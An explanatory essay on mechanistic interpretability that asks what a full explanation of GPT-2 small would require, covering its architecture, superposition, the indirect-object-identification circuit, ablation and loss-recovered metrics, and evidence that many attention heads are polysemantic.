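# What counts as fully interpreting a small language model

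## What is there to explain in a model the size of GPT-2?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers set up a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the network's weights or parameters, until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the network's procedure by hand. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda compares this task to turning a compiled program back into source code. The program runs and every byte is available, but a person still has to work out what the pieces do.

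Much of this work concerns GPT-2 small, the smallest of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given English text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It became the standard case because its weights are public, it handles real language, and it is small enough for researchers to run the same experiment on it thousands of times. It does not handle language very well. One sample on its model card, Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, continues the opening "Hello, I'm a language model," with "a language for thinking, a language for expressing thoughts." The card lists about ten million downloads a month, and TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, uses GPT-2 small as its demonstration model.

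### One token's path through the network

Most readers would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Before GPT-2 processes this text, software splits it into tokens, words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A token includes the space before a word, so "Hello" at the start of a text and "Hello" after a space are different tokens (numbers 15496 and 18435), and the model has to learn a separate representation for each during training.

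For the last token, "to", the model looks up a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding, and adds another 768 that encode its position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector kept for each position and updated from the first layer to the last. Each of its 768 coordinates is called a channel. Each of the twelve layers computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. A layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, and a normalisation step rescales the vector before each block.

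The attention block moves information between positions. In GPT-2 small it has twelve heads, and each head does the following for the token "to":

1. It multiplies the stream at "to" by a learned matrix, which gives a query of 64 numbers.
2. It multiplies the stream at "to" and at every earlier position by a second matrix, which gives each position a key, and by a third, which gives each a value. Keys and values also have 64 numbers.
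3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by 8, the square root of 64. The softmax function (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns these scores into attention weights that sum to 1.
4. It averages the values with those weights, expands the result to 768 numbers with an output matrix, and adds them to the stream at "to".

The weight on position j from position i is a(i, j) = softmax(q(i) · k(j) / √64), and the head's output is the sum over j of a(i, j) v(j) W, where W is the output matrix. This notation is slightly simplified from *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found heads in the later layers that put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary" at this step, and whose output raises the score of whichever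 name they attend to. The paper calls these name mover heads.

The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function that flattens most negative values to nearly zero, and uses a second matrix to return to 768. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the 3,072 values after the nonlinearity. This makes sense because the nonlinearity acts on each value separately, so a rotation before it generally can't be undone after it. By contrast, one could rotate the 64 value channels of a head, undo the rotation in the output matrix, and have the same model, so there is no special reason to expect a single channel to be meaningful.

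After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which in GPT-2 is the transpose of the embedding table. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns them into probabilities. Every head and MLP only adds to the stream, so if the final rescaling is held fixed, one can calculate how much each contributes directly to every logit. Each also contributes indirectly, through any later parts that take its output as input, and most of the difficulty lies in these indirect contributions.

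### Counting the parts

The configuration in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation and the MLP width in Modular's *Step 01* are enough to count the parameters. The figures for the blocks include bias terms.

| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding (also the unembedding) | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embedding | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention | 12 layers × 12 heads = 144 heads, 64 channels each | 28,348,416 |
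| MLPs | 12 layers × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons | 56,669,184 |
| Normalisation | 25 steps | 38,400 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

Some sources give other totals. OpenAI first mistakenly gave 117 million. TransformerLens gives 80 million, probably because it leaves out the embeddings; the twelve layers alone have about 85 million. Two thirds of those 85 million are in the MLPs, but the best-known explanations of GPT-2's behaviour are mostly about attention heads.

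### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

Anyone with the model's 124 million parameters can compute its exact output on any text. But running the model on one text doesn't explain why it produced that output or help predict its output on the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. The requirement to use knowledge of mechanisms matters because a copy of the model would pass a test of prediction alone.

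Reading the numbers doesn't help much either. GPT-2 small computes some 38 million neuron activations on a full context of 1,024 tokens, and guessing at the procedure behind them is risky. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). A person might add digit by digit and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, although they had all the weights from the start.

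Reverse engineering therefore begins by splitting the network into parts that one can describe separately. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but most of the 36,864 don't stand for a single feature, a property of the input such as "this text is Python code", so researchers can't simply label each neuron with its feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads have the same problem.

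The leading explanation for this is superposition. On this view, a network represents features as directions in activation space, with more directions than the space has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose red has the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the others. The dot product of the activation with a colour's direction gives the reading for that colour. When only red is present, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for the other two. A nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero removes the two false readings and leaves red at 1. When red and green are both present, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is 0.

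So the scheme works as long as the colours rarely occur together, because they interfere with each other when they do. The first channel has a nonzero value for all three colours, so someone who studied it alone would conclude that it stands for nothing in particular, even though the representation as a whole is orderly.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement. The researchers trained small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were usually active, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning that most were zero on any given input, it stored additional ones at oblique angles. The researchers had built the features themselves, so they could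 check the result against the known features. Nobody can do that for GPT-2, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed as an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful. It has been useful in motivating sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations in terms of a larger dictionary of features.

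### Circuits, and how to score them

A node is any piece of the model that an explanation treats as a single unit, such as a head, neuron, channel or feature. A circuit is a set of nodes and the connections between them that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. For the Mary-and-John sentences, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and heads called name movers copy the remaining name.

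Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a node's activation with a value that lacks its normal information (zero, an average, or the activation from another input) and seeing what changes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Researchers usually estimate it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the performance remains.

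Two common measures of a language model's performance are cross-entropy loss and perplexity. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Lower is better. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a mean probability of 49% on their sentences. A single prompt with that probability has a loss of −ln 0.49, or about 0.71. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Hugging Face lists a perplexity of 29.41 for GPT-2 small on WikiText2, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, which corresponds to a loss of about 3.4.

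The other measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. For "Mary" against "John", it averages 3.56 over 100,000 of Wang and colleagues' examples, and the right name has the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". With everything outside the 26-head circuit ablated, the average difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of its original value.

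The logit difference is convenient because it isolates one choice, but it doesn't measure anything else. Nanda points out that in this task it doesn't show whether the model predicts either name at all, since a word like "the" could score higher than both. Suppose an ablation lowered both names' logits by 5 and left all other logits unchanged. The logit difference would still be 3.56, but the probability of "Mary", if it started at 49%, would drop below 1%, and the loss would rise from 0.71 to about 5.

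### One behaviour, or all text

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Their circuit explains how GPT-2 chooses between two names in sentences of that form, which is a very small part of what the model does. When they inserted a short sentence about Mary's day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice, the model scored "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. They had expected such errors because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, and this counts in the circuit's favour. But they could not fully explain what happened inside the model even on these similar sentences, where some of the heads also attended to the second "Mary".

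They also left the MLPs unexplained. Ablating any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but ablating all the MLPs after the first together made the model unable to do the task.

Collecting circuits of this kind, one behaviour at a time, may not be enough to explain GPT-2, because a part can do different things in different contexts. Researchers already knew of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help to predict whatever followed it. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the same kind of head mainly supplies information about the position of the first "John". A description of the head that is correct for one set of prompts may therefore be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, for another.

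Superposition probably makes this worse. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) distinguish explaining a model's behavior on a specific example from analyzing its circuits more generally. They regard interference weights, which are connections that arise from the overlap between features, as a central obstacle to the more general analysis. A single example is easier to explain because most features are inactive on it, and one can ignore their connections. An analysis that covers all text has to account for those connections, since every feature is active somewhere.

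For the whole model, then, the natural score is the loss on ordinary text rather than a logit difference on chosen prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, with Wikipedia removed, but never released it. So anyone who wants to test an explanation on the kind of text the model learned from has to pick a substitute.

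## What would a full explanation have to contain?

Researchers have no agreed definition of a fully explained network. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should aim for full understanding, but admits that it has no watertight definition of the goal.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: split the network into parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the proposal. If the test fails, the researcher revises the proposal or splits the network differently.

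We can't tell from these steps when an explanation is complete. Wang and colleagues went through all three for the Mary-and-John sentences and still left most of GPT-2 unexplained. A standard for a full explanation needs four more requirements, making five in total: how much the account covers, how small its parts are, how hard the test is, and whether a person can follow the result.

| Requirement | An account that would fail it |
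|---|---|
| It covers the whole model and all the text the model handles | A circuit for one type of sentence that leaves out the MLPs |
| Its units are small | A diagram with one box per layer |
| It states what each unit and each connection does | A map of which features affect which, with no descriptions |
| A person can follow it | A correct list of several hundred million connections |
| It has passed an intervention that a wrong account would fail | A set of labels that rests only on the texts that activate each unit most |

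### Coverage

An account that leaves out some of GPT-2's heads or neurons may be right about the rest, but the missing parts could change the result on other text. Low coverage is also a common reason for doubting the whole field. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate, argues that current work fails to explain much of models' performance and is therefore probably far from ambitious success. The participant was encouraged overall by the results from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, but not enough to change that view.

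Average loss on ordinary text is the natural way to measure coverage, but it can miss rare behaviour. Suppose an account is completely wrong about one token in a million, and using it in place of the model raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00001, far too little to notice.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's post raised a different problem. Researchers might divide all relevant text into small regions and find a valid explanation for each, but never find one that holds everywhere. These separate explanations would probably not add up to a full one. GPT-2 has to identify the region from the tokens alone, so if researchers sort the text by hand, their explanation omits that part of the computation. Induction heads already pose this problem on a small scale, since a full explanation would have to specify when they play each of their two roles, or give one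 description that fits both.

### Small units, each with a stated function

An explanation with a single node labelled "GPT-2" would pass every faithfulness test, because nothing is left outside the node to ablate. Larger units generally make a test easier to pass, because the test doesn't check the computation inside each unit. This is part of Gao's complaint about the Mary-and-John circuit, which contains over two dozen entire attention heads of 64 channels each. For 26 heads, 1,664 channels would have no individual description.

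Units can also be too small to help. A list of the individual weights, the smallest units available, only reproduces the model. A useful unit has to be small enough that no important computation inside it remains unexplained, but it also has to mean something on its own.

A description of a unit's function has to say what makes the unit active and how its activity affects later units or the output. "Active on city names" covers only the first part. A full explanation also has to describe the connections between units. In GPT-2 small, every neuron adds to the residual stream and every neuron in a later layer reads from it, so there are about 623 million pairs of neurons in which one could directly affect the other, not counting attention.

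Most of these connections would have to be negligible for anyone to describe the rest. Gao, who posts on the web forum LessWrong as leogao, distinguishes there between activation sparsity, where each feature is active only occasionally, and circuit sparsity, where most features have no connection to most other features. Activation sparsity is enough to keep the explanation of a single text short, but an explanation that covers all text also needs circuit sparsity.

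### A test that depends on the explanation

Ablation scores can be high even when the descriptions of the heads are wrong. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit, it kept 87% of the logit difference. Calculating this figure requires a list of the heads in the circuit but not descriptions of what they do, so swapping the descriptions of two heads wouldn't change it. Wang and colleagues had separate evidence for the heads' roles, including where the heads attend.

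For the score to depend on the descriptions, the researcher has to use them in the intervention. Gao proposes two families of metrics that do this:

- Feature quality. The researcher writes an explanation of when a feature activates, uses it to simulate the feature's activations, and puts the simulated values into the model in place of the real ones. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.
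- Circuit faithfulness. The researcher shows that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations in all the ways that the explanation says should make no difference, or with a successor to it. Again, performance should not fall.

The feature metric checks the descriptions of units, and the circuit metric checks the claims about which units and connections matter. Neither sets a maximum size for a unit or a maximum length for the explanation. Someone could apply both to whole attention heads, although a correct description of a head would probably be hard to write. So an explanation that scores well on both would still need separate checks that its units are small and that it is simple.

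### What the score of zero means

According to a post by Gao, every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can think of. Gao doesn't name these metrics or give the measurements, so this is one researcher's summary of the field and not a published result. It is fairly credible, because the zero also applies to the methods of Gao's own team.

Loss recovered is a convenient example of how an explanation can score zero. It is the share of the gap between a crude baseline and the full model that the explanation closes:

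loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) / (baseline loss − model loss)

GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.4 on WikiText2. Spreading probability evenly over the vocabulary gives a baseline loss of 10.8, which is 7.4 higher. If the researcher substitutes the explanation for the real computation and the loss is 7.1, the explanation recovers 3.7 of that 7.4 and scores 50%. If the loss is 10.8, the explanation scores zero because it does no better than the baseline.

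The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a rule based only on token frequency had a loss of 7.1. Measured against that rule, the explanation that scored 50% would score zero. Gao's zero could come from a baseline like this, or it could mean that the metric has a pass mark nothing has reached.

In either case, a zero doesn't imply that researchers know nothing about the model. A demanding test replaces many parts at once, so small errors can add up. As a crude illustration, if the account of each layer preserved 80% of what the next layer needs, only 7% would be left after twelve layers, so an account that was mostly right about every layer could score almost nothing. The 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit is also compatible with Gao's claim, since it comes from a much easier test that used whole heads, one type of sentence and a logit difference between two names.

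A metric on which everything scores zero can't show which of two techniques is better. Gao therefore recommends making progress on weaker metrics and moving to stronger ones over time. He points out that AI capabilities advanced very quickly even though artificial general intelligence is also hard to define. But he thinks researchers have little reason to adopt a stricter metric, because new work may look no more impressive on it than old work. He wants the field to give much more credit for rigour. Researchers may also improve their score on a weak metric by exploiting whatever makes it weak, and get no closer to passing a strong test. Gao expects such flaws to appear and expects researchers to replace the metrics when they do.

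### Defining a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a more philosophical approach. They define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network itself, as opposed to the larger system around it, such as the software that picks a word from the network's probabilities.
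- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, and isn't just a story that makes the output seem reasonable.
- Causal-mechanistic: it traces how one state of the network produces the next, where a correlation between input and output would not be enough.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

To meet the ontic and causal-mechanistic conditions, an explanation of why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" has to identify something inside the network. The claim that particular attention heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit is at least the right kind of explanation. People don't usually give drinks to themselves, which is a good reason to expect "Mary", but that explanation doesn't identify anything inside the network.

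Sharkey and colleagues describe what a researcher should do, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe what the resulting explanation should be like. Both accounts require an explanation to face a test it could fail. The main difference is that Sharkey and colleagues make decomposition an explicit step, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions don't cover the size of the parts. Neither account specifies how much explanation would count as full. The Mary-and-John circuit plausibly meets all four conditions, even though it covers only one type of sentence.

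Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that explanatory faithfulness, their term for how well an explanation fits a model, is well-defined. This can be true even if, as Gao states, full understanding has no watertight definition. One can measure precisely how well an explanation fits without having a principled way to decide how good the fit must be or how fine-grained the explanation must be.

### Two prediction markets

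Anyone who writes a prediction market on full interpretation has to decide what would count. Two people have written one about GPT-2 on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events.

In *leogao's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, Gao announced a market on how likely researchers are to get ambitious mechanistic interpretability "to GPT-2 level". The deadline discussed there is 2028. Gao wants the market to show whether people believe this is a good research direction, and he would settle unusual cases with that purpose in mind. If researchers succeed in time with AI assistants doing much of the work, the market resolves YES. If AI kills everyone before 2028, it resolves N/A or perhaps NO, since the research came too late. If people solve alignment without interpretability and only later use very advanced AI to interpret the model, Gao leans towards N/A.

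The discussion in the thread is about who may do the work and when. It began with a commenter who expected nearly every route to a YES to rely very heavily on AI assistance. Gao sets no requirements there for granularity or ablation. Even if AI may do the work, a person might still have to understand the resulting explanation, and no one in the thread discusses whether that is required.

The other market, Ihor Kendiukhov's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* on Manifold, has much looser terms on units and tests. An explanation may be in terms of "neurons, layers, or attention heads", so a diagram with one box per layer would not be too coarse. The question resolves when the research community broadly agrees that GPT-2 is solved, as shown by papers at leading conferences, agreement in recognised forums, and benchmark studies in which researchers explain,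 predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Isolated claims or papers are not enough, but the terms don't require any particular ablation.

Even the required amount of understanding is unclear. The question's introduction requires sufficient understanding of "the majority" of GPT-2's internal computations, but the resolution criteria require full understanding across a broad range of tasks. The question covers the standard GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019 but doesn't specify which of the four sizes.

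Expert consensus is a weak standard for explanations, because researchers could agree on an account that nobody has rigorously tested, or keep disagreeing about one that has passed rigorous tests. It is still a reasonable way to settle a bet when nobody has a precise definition.

The 33% price shown on one copy of the market doesn't measure how much of GPT-2 has been solved, because the terms rule out partial resolution. A commenter on Manifold pointed out that the title is worded as if the answer were a percentage, while under the terms the market resolves YES on consensus and otherwise stays open indefinitely. Because the market has no date by which it could resolve NO, its price isn't a clear forecast either.

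### Where the requirements conflict

Coverage and simplicity are the hardest requirements to satisfy together. GPT-2 has learned many particular facts about spelling, names, phrases and the world, and an explanation that covers all text has to include them somehow. The top comment on Gao's post argues that reality is very detailed, that AI systems in general inherit much of that detail, and that no person can hold all of it in mind.

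A weaker standard would require only that a person could answer any specific question about the model, given enough time. The commenter replies that this standard has the same problem, because to be certain of an answer about one behaviour, the person must also show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and that again requires knowing the whole model.

A person who read one description a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 15 weeks to get through GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons. The 623 million possible connections between them would take nearly 5,000 years, or about half a year if only one connection in 10,000 mattered. The 15-week estimate is optimistic, because most neurons have no simple description and a dictionary of features would usually be larger than the set of neurons. Still, these figures suggest that whether a person could follow a full explanation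 depends more on how many connections matter than on how many units there are.

A more lenient version of the simplicity requirement would let the account contain long lists if its organisation is simple, just as a person can understand how a dictionary works without memorising its entries. People would need to follow the general mechanisms and be able to look up the particulars, and software could check the whole account against large amounts of text. This would not completely satisfy the commenter, because the check could still miss structure that matters only on very rare text.

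Small units can also conflict with simplicity. The Mary-and-John circuit has 26 nodes if the nodes are heads and 1,664 if they are channels. Smaller units shorten the account only if most of them turn out to be irrelevant. Gao reports that half a dozen channels and neurons can be enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity, but his team trained those models from scratch to be easier to interpret.

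Validation also tends to make explanations longer. "Active on city names" predicts whether a feature is active, but not how strongly. Later parts of the model may depend on that strength, and a description that omits it would score lower on a test with simulated activations. The researcher can raise the score by adding exceptions and exact strengths to the description, but the best-scoring description would be a table of the feature's activation on every text in the test, which explains nothing. Researchers who report such scores should therefore also report the descriptions' length.

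## Why is an explanation in terms of attention heads too coarse?

The Mary-and-John circuit is probably the best-known attempt to explain a behaviour of GPT-2 in terms of whole heads. Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A person could do it in three steps: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that appears twice, and say the one that's left. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit's 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure.

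### The circuit's seven classes of heads

The label 10.7 refers to head 7 in layer 10, with layers and heads both numbered from zero. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, which here is John.

| Class | Heads | Claimed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
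| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, and pass on the same information |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
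| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits, using what they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. They held all other heads at their original values, so the change could reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. They then looked for earlier heads that affected the queries of these three, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued back towards the input.

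The evidence for the name movers is quite strong. The more a name mover attends to a name, the more its output raises that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also passed the representations of names directly through each name mover's output weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

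The S-inhibition heads were harder to describe. They send the name movers two signals, one about which name occurred twice (the token signal) and one about where its first occurrence was (the position signal). By replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, Wang and colleagues could keep or reverse each signal separately. The results fit a simple formula fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × token signal

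Each signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the token signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. When both were reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". But Wang and colleagues didn't know exactly what the position signal contained.

### How the circuit scored

The circuit had to meet three criteria. The first is faithfulness, on which it scored the 87% mentioned earlier; its logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's. A cruder circuit with only 13 of the heads, which left out the negative and backup name movers among others, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it would be the better circuit if faithfulness were the only criterion.

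Completeness is meant to catch omissions. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms that can each do the task. A circuit containing only one of them would be faithful, but if you ablate that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on. So for any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should leave the circuit and the model with similar scores:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

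F is the average logit difference. Wang and colleagues saw the need for this test when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, which is how they found the backup heads. The full circuit did well when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). One of these sets combined a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. Such mixtures reveal little about what the circuit is missing.

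The last criterion, minimality, is that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing that head would then have an effect. Every head passed, but some only barely, with effects ranging from about 37% of the original logit difference for head 0.1 to about 1% for two of the backup heads.

The circuit also correctly predicted that an extra sentence about Mary would cause errors. The error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4% with that sentence, but was only 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John, so the added text alone didn't cause the errors.

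The prediction is only qualitative, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. Taken literally, the three-step procedure would eliminate both names and leave no answer, yet the model still gave "Mary" a higher probability than the other name more than three quarters of the time.

### What a list of heads leaves out

The 26 heads have 1,664 channels and about 5.1 million weights in total, but the account describes each class of heads in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues ran some checks on the weights, such as the copying test for name movers, but left out a fuller analysis of the induction and duplicate token heads for lack of time.

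*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tries to re-explain the circuit using pieces of the weights smaller than attention heads. It found components inside head 4.11 that make the head attend to the previous token, and editing them suppressed this attention at many positions. But it found no component that specifically represented the signal for "token after John", so this part of the explanation remained less precise than intended.

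The MLPs are a bigger gap. Path patching lets information pass through them without requiring an explanation of what they do to it. Yet ablating the first MLP alone reverses the model's preference. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) removed each token's original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output, and GPT-2 small's loss on ordinary web text fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers apparently get the token's identity from this MLP's output, so when a head "attends to Mary" it is reading something that the circuit doesn't explain.

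Averages over many prompts also hide a lot of variation. The standard deviation of the logit difference is about 40%, presumably of its mean, and the researchers who found the circuit had no good hypothesis for why. They suspected that GPT-2 uses subtly different circuits for different templates.

Later work found a difference of this kind by looking at units smaller than heads. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues investigated the unexplained position signal. Wang and colleagues had guessed that it mostly encoded the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Kissane and colleagues split the attention output of layer 5, which contains induction heads, into features and ablated these one at a time. The three features that mattered most all responded to repeated tokens that had earlier appeared just before or just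 after the word "and".

This suggested that the signal is about which side of "and" the repeated name was on. To check this without the autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from sentences that had other names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zero-ablating those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. Five other substitutes for "and" left between 29% and 68%.

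The order of the names matters too. In "Mary and John", the repeated name follows "and", and the S-inhibition signal steers the name movers' attention away from the name after "and". In "John and Mary", it partly steers their attention toward the name after "and". Kissane and colleagues traced this through one S-inhibition head and one name mover, so it may not hold for every pair. Still, "S-inhibition" describes at best half of what the signal does in these prompts. Wang and colleagues had found heads that matter, but a diagram of heads couldn't show what information passed between them.

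### One head can do several jobs

Later parts of the model can use different directions in a head's 64-channel output for different purposes, and only some of these directions need to matter on a given text. So a head could look specialised on IOI sentences and do something unrelated on other text.

Kissane and colleagues tried to find out how common this is by inspecting every head in GPT-2 small. They proceeded as follows:

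1. For each layer, they joined the outputs of the twelve heads into one vector of 768 numbers, before the output matrix, and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite it as a sum of a few features.
2. They cut each feature's direction into twelve slices of 64 numbers, one for each head.
3. They calculated how much of the feature belongs to a head by dividing the length of that head's slice by the total length of all twelve slices.
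4. For each of the 144 heads, they took the ten features with the highest share and judged by hand whether these were related.

In 14 heads, all ten features appeared to be related. Another 8 heads had one or two exceptions, 4 had two clear groups, and the remaining 118 were more mixed. Kissane and colleagues therefore estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, counting every head outside the first 14. The figure is about 85% if the 8 heads with one or two exceptions are also left out.

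Both numbers depend on how broadly one groups features. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 track the topic or context of a text, but the annotator called the head polysemantic because the contexts differ. Someone else might reasonably have called it a single "context" head. The autoencoders could also have learned misleading features. On the other hand, ten features are a small sample, and a head that looks simple in its top ten may have other roles. I don't put much weight on the exact percentage, but most heads would look simple only after a lot of regrouping.

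The autoencoder features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and also helps to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web links. For this one head, Kissane and colleagues ran a separate check that didn't rely on autoencoders. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one by one. Ablating 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks. The same head is also a backup name mover in the IOI circuit. Copying digits and copying names might be one job, but it is hard to see how predicting link endings could be part of it.

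Other papers also describe heads with more than one function. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also take part in copying and in handling acronyms. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the weights of individual heads into separate directions and assigns several functions to name mover 9.6, including one related to the start of a sequence. This is fairly discouraging because name movers are the best-understood class of heads in the IOI circuit.

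Polysemantic heads make ablation harder to interpret. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, ablating such a head disrupts all of its functions at once, so the result shows that the head is important but not what it does. Using a narrow set of prompts helps isolate one function, but then the explanation covers only those prompts.

Even heads with the same label can behave differently. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues found that 5.5 responds when a single token repeats, while 5.1 mostly responds only when at least two tokens in a row repeat. They took real examples of longer repetitions and changed one token so that only one match remained. 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43.

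### One job can be spread over several heads

Every head in a layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so later layers only receive the total. If three heads each write a third of a signal, the rest of the model can use it just as well as if one head had written all of it, so training doesn't generally favour keeping each job within one head. It does favour grouping by head somewhat, because all 64 value channels of a head share one set of attention weights. This suits jobs that need information from a single place, which may be part of why previous token heads are so easy to recognise.

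*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes a situation in which training would favor spreading one task across several heads. Suppose the information the model should take from one token depends on another token elsewhere in the text. A head that attends only to the first token gets no information about the second, but heads that attend to different tokens can solve the problem together if their outputs reinforce or cancel each other in the right combinations. This explanation comes from a one-layer model without MLPs, so it is unclear how much of the spreading in GPT-2 it accounts for.

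Methods that don't assume heads are the units find jobs spread across several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* reports that about 25% of its learned attention units are spread this way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights of attention layers into components and finds that these usually span several heads, even for behaviour as simple as attending to the previous token. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the methods define their units differently. Kissane and colleagues' survey would miss most of these spread-out jobs, because it deliberately selects features that depend mainly on one head.

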